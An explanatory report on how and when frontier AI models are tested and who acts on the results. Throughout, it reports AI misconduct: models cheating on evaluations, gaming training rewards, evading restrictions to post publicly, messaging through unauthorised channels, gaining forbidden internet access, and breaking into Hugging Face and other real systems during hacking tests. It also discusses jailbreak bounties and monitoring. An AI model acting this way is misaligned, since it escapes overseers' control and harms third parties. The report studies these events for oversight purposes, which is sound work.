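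OpenAI gave the first precautionary High rating for hacking to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests: competition puzzles, attacks on flawed web applications, and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considers a high score on all three necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the tests lack the defenders and clutter of real networks. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had not been consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to meet the requirements on all three, although it did no better than its predecessor on the puzzles and only slightly better on the web applications, at 90 per cent against 87.

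Like the screens described earlier, these three tests are informative mainly when a model fails them. Once models pass all three, OpenAI can report only that it can't rule the capability out, and this won't change until someone builds a harder test.

Precaution can also become a habit. In August 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5 in almost the same words about biology as it had used for ChatGPT agent. By July 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and hacking, including the two cheaper ones.

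Classifying a model as High without definitive evidence protects its users, but outsiders learn less from the label. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model that "hits" High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had said in its announcement that there was no definitive evidence of that. A reader who saw only Altman's post would think a test had found the danger. Developers could avoid this confusion by publishing the classification with a rough probability that the model has crossed the threshold.

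### Eleven hours or 270?

In the cases so far, testers could not tell what a score meant for the real world. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, they could not agree on the score itself. METR measures a model's "50 per cent time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR (2026) reported in June that the model had tried to cheat on some of its tasks, and that the estimate depended enormously on how to count those attempts.

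| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, on the first count, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. On the last, it could handle tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. Excluding the cheating would leave METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and based its judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

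How useful such a measurement is depends on the decision. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 4 hours. Even the lowest figure in the table is higher than that, so the developer would know to add the safeguards without settling how to score cheating. If the promise applied above 40 hours, whether the safeguards were required would depend on the scoring rule. METR could then learn more by designing tasks that are harder to cheat on, rather than rerunning the same ones. The cheating is also evidence about the model's tendencies, which a developer would want when deciding how closely to supervise the model, whatever its time horizon.

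### Test the model again, or test the safeguards?

Some of these results suggest that a developer that already has safeguards in place should stop trying to prove that the model needed them. It has decided to use them, at least for now, but it has not shown that they work.

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards rely heavily on filters, separate AI models that monitor Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous material. The filters are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past all the defences. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic and the security company HackerOne offered rewards to people who could find one while the filters were protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This programme and other attack exercises turned up a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic found ways to fix them. Besides leading directly to repairs,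 this work stays useful for longer than a trial with novices, because the same filters can protect the next model.

The worked example assumed that strong safeguards always work. Suppose instead that there is a 20 per cent chance they have a hole that lets all the harm through. An attack exercise would find an existing hole 80 per cent of the time, and repairing it would cost 1. With p = 0.5, each repair prevents an expected loss of 50, for a net gain of 49. The exercise finds a hole in 16 per cent of cases, so it is worth 0.16 × 49, or about 7.8, compared with 5 for a perfect test of the model's capabilities. But if the chance of a hole is only 5 per cent, as it may be once the safeguards are no longer new, the exercise is worth about 2, which is less than the 3.1 from the capability test that catches 98 per cent of dangerous models.

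It is also worth testing for the next capability threshold. A model that is 50 per cent likely to have crossed one threshold may be only 5 or 10 per cent likely to have crossed the one above it, and at those probabilities the standard test is worth 2.2 or 6.3. These values assume that the developer could respond to a positive result. Anthropic's leaders think models could well reach the next levels within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to protect models from state-backed attackers in that time, short of a pause or something close to one, and Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause. Tests for those levels would therefore have to inform smaller steps, such as limiting who can use a model.

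There are still two good reasons to keep measuring what the model can do. The first is that evidence of low risk could reduce the ongoing burden of safeguards. Karnofsky lists some of what this involves: engineers have to fit filters into live systems and keep them up to date, customers complain when harmless requests are blocked, and somebody has to judge each request for an exemption. He is unsure whether strong protection against jailbreaks in this one area was worth the effort.

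The strength of this reason depends on how much the safeguards cost. If strong safeguards cost 1 instead of 10, the action threshold falls to 1 per cent and even the test that catches 98 per cent of dangerous models becomes worthless. If they cost 30, the standard test, which was worth nothing at a cost of 10, is worth 8.5. Anthropic describes the cost of its ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable, so it probably has little to gain from proving that it could do without them. It would have much more to gain at higher levels, where the safeguards could slow the whole company down. Any such proof would also have to cover the models in use by then.

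The other reason is that other people have not yet acted. Anthropic admits that its uncertainty makes a weak case for asking the rest of the industry or governments to act. The government in the earlier example restricts AI developers only if it puts the chance of danger at 80 per cent or more. If it shares the developer's estimate of 50 per cent, a positive result from the standard test raises its estimate to 82 per cent, which is enough for it to act. The test that was worth nothing to the developer could therefore be valuable to others. A government that starts at 5 per cent would reach only 19 per cent after the same result, and would need several independent positive results before acting.

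For a developer's own next decision, testing new safeguards will often be a better use of limited staff than a slow, expensive capability trial. Such a trial makes more sense for informing people who have taken no precautions. Its designers should find out beforehand how large an effect would persuade those people, and recruit enough participants to detect it. The novice trial might have been more useful if the companies and officials following it had agreed in advance how they would respond to a finding that language models made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed.

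## When in a model's life should it be tested?

The results of the trial with novices came out after developers had replaced the models used in it. A result can also come too late to affect decisions about a single model, because its developer has fewer options as development proceeds. Before training, a company can still decide not to build the model, but it can't take back the weights once it has published them.

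An early test leaves the developer more options but gives a less accurate result, because further training will change the model. In the worked example, the developer starts with a 10 per cent chance that its model is dangerous. Suppose strong safeguards cost 25 instead of 10 if the developer adds them late, because it then has to redesign a finished product and delay a launch. Running the standard test at that point reduces the expected loss from 10 to 7.75. Halfway through training, the safeguards would still cost 10, but a test of the half-trained model flags only 70 per cent of dangerous models instead of 90. This early test reduces the expected loss to 5.5. Even if it flagged only half of the dangerous models, it would reduce the expected loss more than the late test does.

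The comparison overstates the value of the early test in one respect, because later training can make a safe model dangerous. An early pass therefore goes out of date faster than an early fail.

### Steps that nobody can undo

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies a similar problem about land. A government can develop a wilderness now or wait until it knows more about what the wilderness is worth. Because development is permanent and waiting keeps both choices available, a government that ignores what it could learn by waiting will underestimate the case for waiting. Arrow and Fisher called the omitted value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

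Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set out the argument with two periods, and their version applies well to publishing a model's weights. For example, a developer might have the choice of publishing now or in three months, when a trial will show for certain whether the model is dangerous. Publishing now brings a gain of 4 during those months. Afterwards, published weights bring a gain of 20 if the model is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. The chance of danger is again 10 per cent.

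- Publish now: 4 + (0.9 × 20) − (0.1 × 100) = 12
- Wait, then publish whatever the trial shows: (0.9 × 20) − (0.1 × 100) = 8
- Wait, then publish only if the model is safe: 0.9 × 20 = 18

A developer that forgets about the trial will publish now, because publishing seems to be worth 12 and waiting only 8. If it plans to use the trial, waiting is worth 18, so it will wait. The quasi-option value is 18 − 8 = 10, and publishing at once would be right only if the first three months were worth more than 10. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to wait that a large enough gain can outweigh. With only the standard fallible test, waiting would be worth 13.4, and a gain of more than 5.4 from the first three months would justify publishing at once.

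The answer changes if the developer offers the model through its own servers, because it can then launch now, collect the 4, and withdraw the model if the trial finds danger. The expected value is 22, assuming optimistically that users do no harm in the first three months. Still, a slow trial that finishes after a launch can be useful only if the developer can reverse the launch.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Fisher and Hanemann discuss an exception, in which only development produces the information. For example, an oil company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. That strengthens the case for drilling, but only for a few exploratory wells if those would settle the question. Some failures of AI models likewise appear only when people use them, which is a reason to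 run a small, closely watched and reversible trial before a full release.

### Before and during training

Before training, a developer can still choose how large a model to build, what to leave out of its training data, and which safeguards to start work on. The model doesn't exist yet, so the developer has to learn from earlier models, small trial versions and the training material. In August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company was first running smaller-scale training and tests to see how the model behaved.

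Developers can also test the training tasks. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing them faster than it could check them, and some allowed a model to earn rewards by cheating. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use for problems ranging from cheating to faulty setup, and reinstated them only after repairs.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that this work matters. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks with known loopholes. In simulations, the model then attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour.

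During training, the developer can stop, change the tasks or return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from earlier in the run. If it finds a problem early, it has less computing time to throw away. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it didn't detect a tendency to cheat until late in training.

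Low capability scores at a training checkpoint aren't very reliable, because the model may not yet have learned to use its tools or follow instructions well. Bad habits are easier to catch early, since they can show up in training records even while the model is failing most of its tasks.

### Danger before release

Once staff start using a model, the company has to decide who may use it, which tools and networks it can reach, and how closely to watch it. Testers can now see how it behaves over long, real tasks. But a model with tools can act on the outside world, and a late test result can't undo what the model has already done.

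OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to the model and monitored it, and it behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. Once, when told to post its results only on OpenAI's internal messaging service, it got around its restrictions and posted them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but others had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cite it. The post revealed only a technique for training small models, but OpenAI could not have taken back something dangerous either.

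OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. When it replayed some of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI also found that improving a model's results on the new tests made the model behave more safely in use. The limited trial revealed problems that OpenAI could then address, though it failed to contain one of them.

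The next day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a much more serious incident. Its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring tests only before release would not have covered it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first signs to two months earlier:

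| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents through an unauthorised channel |
| 26 May | An agent gains internet access that it should not have |
| Late May | An OpenAI team observes both kinds of behaviour |
| 4–5 July | Agents cause an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the affected system, and agents regain internet access |
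| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity and then to the link with Hugging Face |

The agents obtained credentials and limited private data from Hugging Face, and later gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data. Somebody at the company had seen the warning signs in May, early enough to change the decision to resume the hacking tests. But the leaders of the July response did not know about the messages or understand their importance, and the tests resumed.

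OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that estimate after improving that system using what it learned from the incident.

The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and kept attacking after it recognised that the system was real. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real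 systems. A third stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. In a congressional letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that it had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic found the incidents within two days once it looked, but it had previously reviewed only a sample of most test records after the fact.

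Both companies had run the tests without their usual product safeguards because they wanted to measure the models' underlying abilities. Testing this way carries its own risks, but testers can reduce them without losing much information. Before the breach, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task has a solution before they set it, since agents tend to look for other ways to complete a task when the intended one doesn't work.

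### The pauses that followed

| Company | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff access to the long-running model | Until it had new tests and monitoring, then restored in limited form |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests, from 23 July | Internal tests briefly, external ones for longer, with both running again by 31 August |
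| Anthropic | Higher-risk training tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still on hold on 31 August |

Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's two-week pause as the first time the company had halted any AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI paused partly because of the breach and partly because it had concluded that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. Anthropic's pause also followed another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2026).

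These pauses show that developers can still change a good deal before release, but also that finding a problem late can be disruptive. OpenAI had to stop work across its research systems and let each type of work resume separately.

### Rules for models that stay inside

The rules are weaker for internal models than for released ones. The EU Code guarantees a full risk assessment only before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in response to EU and Californian law, covers the company's released models, but covers internal ones only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Anthropic has a 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of a riskier internal model, and its staff may already be using the model before then.

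OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. It now monitors the written reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during any testing or reinforcement learning that involves tools. For Astra models, the rule covers all tool use.

A company may never release its most capable model to the public. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Safeguards designed for customers can also miss people closer to the company, such as contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover these contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

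To guard against dangers that come from the model's own actions, a developer should check the model's behaviour and the barriers around it before the model first gets tools, powerful permissions or a possible route to the internet. Testing for misuse by customers can usually wait until closer to release.

### The last weeks before release

Shortly before release, a developer can still cancel or delay the release, restrict who gets the model, strengthen the filters, or keep the weights private. Testers can examine nearly the same product that customers will use, which makes their results more accurate than any earlier ones, though lack of time is their main problem.

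The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives durations for three tiers of testing. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Standard tests, which add manual work and some attacks by experts, take another one to two weeks. The most intensive tests, which can include trials with human volunteers, can take several weeks. If each tier has to wait for the one before, all three need more than a month. The EU Code's 20 business days would then be too short for all three. The institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was barely enough time to finish the first tier.

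More time would help, but pre-release tests can still miss problems they weren't designed to find. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. A model passes if it stops and reports the fault, which earlier models might not have done. But this test covers a known failure, and the next failure may be different.

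Embedded evaluators could ease the shortage of time. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting them in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. The METR and Apollo placements followed in October and November. People who work inside a company for months can prepare tests on checkpoints and use the final weeks to repeat them. They may also see warning signs in training that a visitor with access to one finished model would miss.

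The investigation after the Hugging Face breach shows how much the terms of access matter. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the signs in May. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months. A few embedded staff will not have time to examine everything either, and the company still decides what they may see. They are most useful if they can raise a concern with someone who has the power to stop a training run.

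### After release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can still withdraw it, limit its tools or change its filters in response to a new test. If the company has published the weights, it can no longer control who can get the model. The test result may still help people defend themselves and help the company decide whether to publish its next model.

Public use can expose problems that earlier tests missed. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users found the model far too flattering. OpenAI's release checks had no specific test for this. The update ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company could correct the mistake fairly easily.

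A released model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights. The AI Security Institute suggests testing again after three kinds of change:

- The developer updates the model or adds features, such as web search, a longer memory for text, or a way for customers to fine-tune it.
- Outsiders find ways to get more out of it, such as new software for running it as an agent.
- Outsiders discover new ways around its safeguards.

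The institute would also test a model that outperforms the previous best model on general benchmarks, whether during training or after release. Companies have adopted some of these triggers alongside others based on computing power or elapsed time. OpenAI must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

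In the worked example, a negative result leaves the chance of danger at 1.4 per cent, below the testing range, so repeating the test is worth nothing. If a new agent tool raises the chance to 5 per cent, a fresh test is worth 2.2. It is therefore sensible to retest a cleared model after any event that could push its chance of danger back into the range. The second test must use the new tool, or it will probably repeat the mistakes of the first.

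Monitoring can show that something has changed, but it is a poor way to compare models. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use self-driving cars to explain why. California used to collect reports of each time a test car disengaged its automatic driving. Companies chose different roads and conditions, and the reports left out some of their testing, so a lower count did not mean a safer car. Crash reports also need a denominator, as do reports of chatbot incidents. If one chatbot causes 50 serious incidents in 10 million conversations and another causes 10 in 1 million, the second has a fifth as many incidents but twice the rate.

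The absence of detected failures is also weak evidence about rare disasters. After a million conversations without a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, even if the monitors would have caught every failure. Attackers may not have tried yet, or they may be running published weights on computers the developer can't see.

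### How often is often enough?

Problems can start at any stage, which is an argument for testing all the time. A simple calculation shows when that is worth the cost. Let c be the cost of one check, d the cost of each day that a fault goes unnoticed, and λ the average number of new faults per day. A developer that checks every k days pays c / k a day for checks. Each fault goes unnoticed for k / 2 days on average, which costs another λdk / 2 a day. The total is lowest when:

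k = √(2c / λd)

Suppose a check costs as much as half a day of training, a fault starts once every 100 days, and an unnoticed fault wastes all the training done since it began. The best interval between checks is then 10 days. If the model can reach outside systems, and each day a fault goes unnoticed therefore costs 25 times as much, the best interval falls to 2 days.

The formula assumes that damage builds up steadily and that every check finds the fault. A break-in can be over in hours, so periodic checks are unsuitable for catching one. OpenAI instead runs automatic monitors continuously and pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That is a lot, but it is easier to justify for a model with tools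 and weak safeguards than for one that can only answer questions.

Adding people to read test results is harder than adding computers to run tests. At Anthropic, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use. More alerts and rounds of testing will not help if nobody has time to read the results properly.

Developers should schedule slow tests that need many experts around the next irreversible step. A developer that plans to publish weights in December and needs an eight-week laboratory trial could start the trial in September on a late checkpoint. It would then have time to repeat the quick tests on the finished model, and to delay publication if that model did noticeably better than the checkpoint.

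## Whose decisions can a test result change?

In most of the examples so far, the developer decides what to do about a test result, because it controls the model and can respond in more ways than anyone else. But a result can also change what governments, customers and voters do.

| Decision-maker | Possible responses | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's leaders | Delay or cancel a release, add safeguards, restrict access, change the training | Launch dates, competitors, the cost of safeguards |
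| Government testing institutes | Tell the developer about a flaw, advise ministers, publish findings | Often need the developer's permission to test, and may have no power to block a release |
| Regulators with legal powers | Demand information, test the model, restrict it, fine the company | Need legal grounds, and their strongest actions are disruptive |
| Legislators | Write new duties or thresholds into law, fund more testing | Slow, with many other issues to deal with |
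| Organisations that buy or deploy models | Choose another model, limit its tasks, have staff check its work | Know little about how the model will behave in their own setting |
| The public | Stop using a product, vote, put pressure on companies and politicians | Mostly hear about tests through the news |

These groups also influence one another. A government institute that cannot stop a release may find a flaw that the developer then fixes, and a news story about a test may lead a regulator to ask questions. So a tester choosing between two tests needs to know whose response matters most.

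### One test, different values

The standard test is worth 6.3 to the developer, whose strong safeguards cost 10. Suppose a public authority also puts the chance of danger at 10 per cent and the harm at 100. Its only option is to take the model off the market, which would prevent the harm but lose benefits worth 60. Its action threshold is therefore 60 / 100, or 60 per cent. A positive result raises the chance of danger only to 33 per cent, so the authority would leave the model on the market after either result, and the test is worth nothing to it.

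The test is also worthless to a hospital that can switch to a safe rival model at an extra cost of 1. The hospital's action threshold is 1 per cent, so it would switch even after a negative result.

A stricter test might flag only 60 per cent of dangerous models but clear 99 per cent of safe ones. A positive result from this test would raise the chance that a model is dangerous to 87 per cent.

| User | Cost of acting | Action threshold | Value of the standard test | Value of the strict test |
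|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Developer | 10 | 10% | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Authority | 60 | 60% | 0 | 1.9 |

The developer should choose the standard test and the authority should choose the strict one, even though they agree about the model. The strict test misses four in ten dangerous models, which matters a lot to the developer because its safeguards are cheap. The authority cares more about false alarms because it would lose 60 from each one.

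These values depend on how much harm each user counts. A company may ignore harm to strangers that it will never have to pay for. If the authority counts that harm and puts the total at 1,000, its action threshold falls to 6 per cent. With no test result, it would then ban the model. The standard test would be worth 33.8 because it would usually show that a ban was unnecessary.

They also depend on the authority's powers. Suppose the harm is again 100, but the authority can ban only the model's riskiest uses, which would cost 8 and prevent 40 per cent of the harm. It would ban them whenever the chance of danger was above 20 per cent. A positive result from the standard test is now enough to make it act, and the test is worth 1.4 to it. Giving a regulator a milder power can therefore make existing tests more useful.

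Adding up the values in the table would not give the test's value to society, because one user's response can make another's unnecessary. If the developer adds strong safeguards after every positive result, the authority has no reason to withdraw the model. The authority would do better to check that the developer added the safeguards and that they work.

### When one test is better for everyone

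The tester could avoid choosing between users by finding a test that is better for all of them. In the early 1950s the mathematician David Blackwell proved that test A is at least as valuable as test B to every user, whatever their prior, options or losses, if and only if someone could produce B's results by adding noise to A's. Adding noise here means changing some results at random, without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

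For example, suppose a careless clerk records one in nine of the standard test's positive results as negative. The recorded results then flag 80 per cent of dangerous models and clear 82 per cent of safe ones. They can't be worth more to anyone than the original results, because they are the same results with mistakes added. Their value to the developer falls from 6.3 to 5.6. Somebody comparing the two sets of figures might still think that the recorded results suit a user who worries about false alarms, because they clear slightly more safe models.

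The standard and strict tests are not related in this way. Randomly changing the standard test's results cannot make its positives as reliable as the strict test's. Randomly turning three-quarters of the strict test's negatives into positives would make it flag 90 per cent of dangerous models, but it would then also flag about 75 per cent of safe ones. Because random changes cannot turn either test's results into the other's, which test is better depends on the decision. Most pairs of tests are like this, so a single ranking of tests by quality will be wrong for some users.

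The theorem also applies to how testers publish their results. A "pass" or "fail" verdict contains less information than the scores behind it, and anyone with the scores could work out the verdict. A reader who has time to study the scores therefore can't be worse off for receiving them as well, though an official with only a minute may still need the verdict.

### What governments can do with a result

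The UK AI Security Institute tests models, tells developers what it finds, advises the government and publishes some of its results. It is not a regulator and cannot block a release, so its results can change one only if somebody else acts on them. It is probably most effective when it finds a problem that the developer can fix without giving up the launch, such as a new jailbreak. The institute also depends on companies to provide their models, which is why September's reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would withhold new ones were serious.

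The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

So far the Commission seems to have relied on its mildest power, asking questions. The first formal requests date from 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports further questions in November. The Commission had already asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models on the market. This time it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which agents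 had escaped from test environments, including how many there had been and which had happened in Europe.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO and other journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said requests for information always come first and investigations could follow. Later that month, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

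Sending a letter takes the Commission little effort, so even weak evidence can justify it. Restricting a model would need much stronger evidence, probably good enough to survive a challenge in court. The Commission's questions concern what the law requires of companies as well as how dangerous their models are. If an outside test found an ability that a company's own assessment had missed, the Commission might have reason to examine that assessment even if the ability was harmless.

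The US federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system for examining advanced models before public release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The vice president defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

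Each company that signed the accord promised four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor its models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent board committee that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The signatories accept that its measures could become law later, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

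Under the accord, then, the company's own board must respond to an outside evaluator's findings. The evaluator's job is to find out whether the controls work, so an attempt to get past the safeguards or monitoring would serve that purpose better than another capability score.

On 4 October the president announced a federal Super Intelligence Force, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. A rougher test that finishes in December could still influence that report, but a laboratory trial that finishes in March would be too late. US states will also make some decisions, and several were already investigating by November, according to Virkkunen.

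### Organisations that buy AI

A manager choosing a model for a call centre wants to know whether it will save staff time or give them more answers to check. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that ordinary benchmarks can't show this, because they leave out the many ways people phrase requests, interpret answers and work around a tool's faults. A model may have an "11 per cent hallucination rate", for example, but the manager doesn't know what it is 11 per cent of, or whether the mistakes would occur in the call centre's own work. Staff lose time correcting the mistakes they notice, and the ones they miss reach customers.

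Schwartz and Waters are setting up a forum called FRAME to collect this evidence. In its "testing sandbox", large panels of people will use commercial AI systems online for realistic tasks and describe what they did. A "metrics hub" will then turn their experiences into indicators that managers can compare. This should give buyers more useful evidence than exam scores do, if the panels' tasks resemble the buyers' work. FRAME will have succeeded if managers choose or set up their systems differently after seeing the indicators.

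Most buyers have less use for tests of dangerous capabilities. A call centre gains little by learning that its model could help somebody make a weapon, since the victims would mostly be strangers and refusing to buy the model would not stop the attacker from using it. A test of whether the model exceeds its permissions is more relevant, because the buyer would suffer the damage and can limit the model's access. The law may give some buyers further reasons to care. EU rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit checks, will apply from 2 December 2027, later than planned, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

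### Designing tests for policymakers

People who want governments to act often design their tests with officials in mind. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, Wei recommends this approach on behalf of the evaluation team at RAND, an American think tank. Testers should first ask whether demonstrating a capability would lead officials to pay attention and act. This may mean choosing a capability that relates to officials' existing concerns, even if it is not the most worrying in itself. It also helps if officials already have a way to respond, such as export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention.

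Wei also advises testers to balance realism against cost and to explain the result in terms of a specific threat, because an official may have only a minute to read a one-page summary and can't judge the risk from a score alone. RAND tests many models on many benchmarks so that officials can see the whole field.

This advice applies the report's three opening questions to governments. It has the same drawback, since dangers that officials have not thought of may go untested.

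The writer Anton Leicht worries more about what happens to results once they enter politics. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, he argues that testers have strong incentives to produce striking results. Journalists pay attention to frightening capabilities, which can also help the developer, because a model that is good at hacking or scheming sounds impressive to customers and investors. How often a model misbehaves gets less attention, because a model that does something alarming 1 per cent of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that does it 50 per cent of the time.

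People also read the same result in opposite ways. If testers report that a model schemed against its users under certain conditions, worried readers notice the scheming, while sceptics notice the conditions. Leicht compares this to the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck.

The sceptics think testers could push almost any model into scheming, so the test would raise false alarms about most safe models. In the worked example, if it flagged 80 per cent of safe models, a positive result would raise the chance of danger only from 10 per cent to 11. Testers can answer this by running the same test on models everyone considers harmless, or by measuring how often the model schemes when nobody has prompted it to. If the harmless models rarely fail, the sceptics' explanation becomes much less plausible.

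Leicht also worries that people will get used to ignoring results. When testers publish alarming findings and the developer releases the model anyway, people may conclude that such findings don't matter. If the model then does no obvious harm, sceptics can use this as a reason to ignore the next warning. He wants each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, which could range from not releasing the model at all to releasing it without limits. It should also make clear whether the danger lies in the current model or in where the technology is heading. The testers need not make the recommendation themselves, since another body could base one on several results.

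Leicht wrote when OpenAI's o1 model was recent, well before the Commission gained its new powers, so his remark that no jurisdiction made releases conditional on specific test results needs checking against current law. His advice about recommendations is still good. A recommendation lets people check later whether the tester raised a false alarm, and it prevents a developer from presenting a worrying result as further evidence of its model's capability. But making one requires weighing costs and benefits, and a testing team may lack the expertise and authority to do that.

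### Are the right people still undecided?

Funders of tests must also choose whose decisions to inform. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, called for proposals for better capability evaluations, with expected grants of $200,000 to $5 million. It reasoned that experts disagree sharply about what AI will soon be able to do, and that if-then commitments can accommodate this disagreement only if the tests are accurate. It worried that existing tests were not ready to support such commitments.

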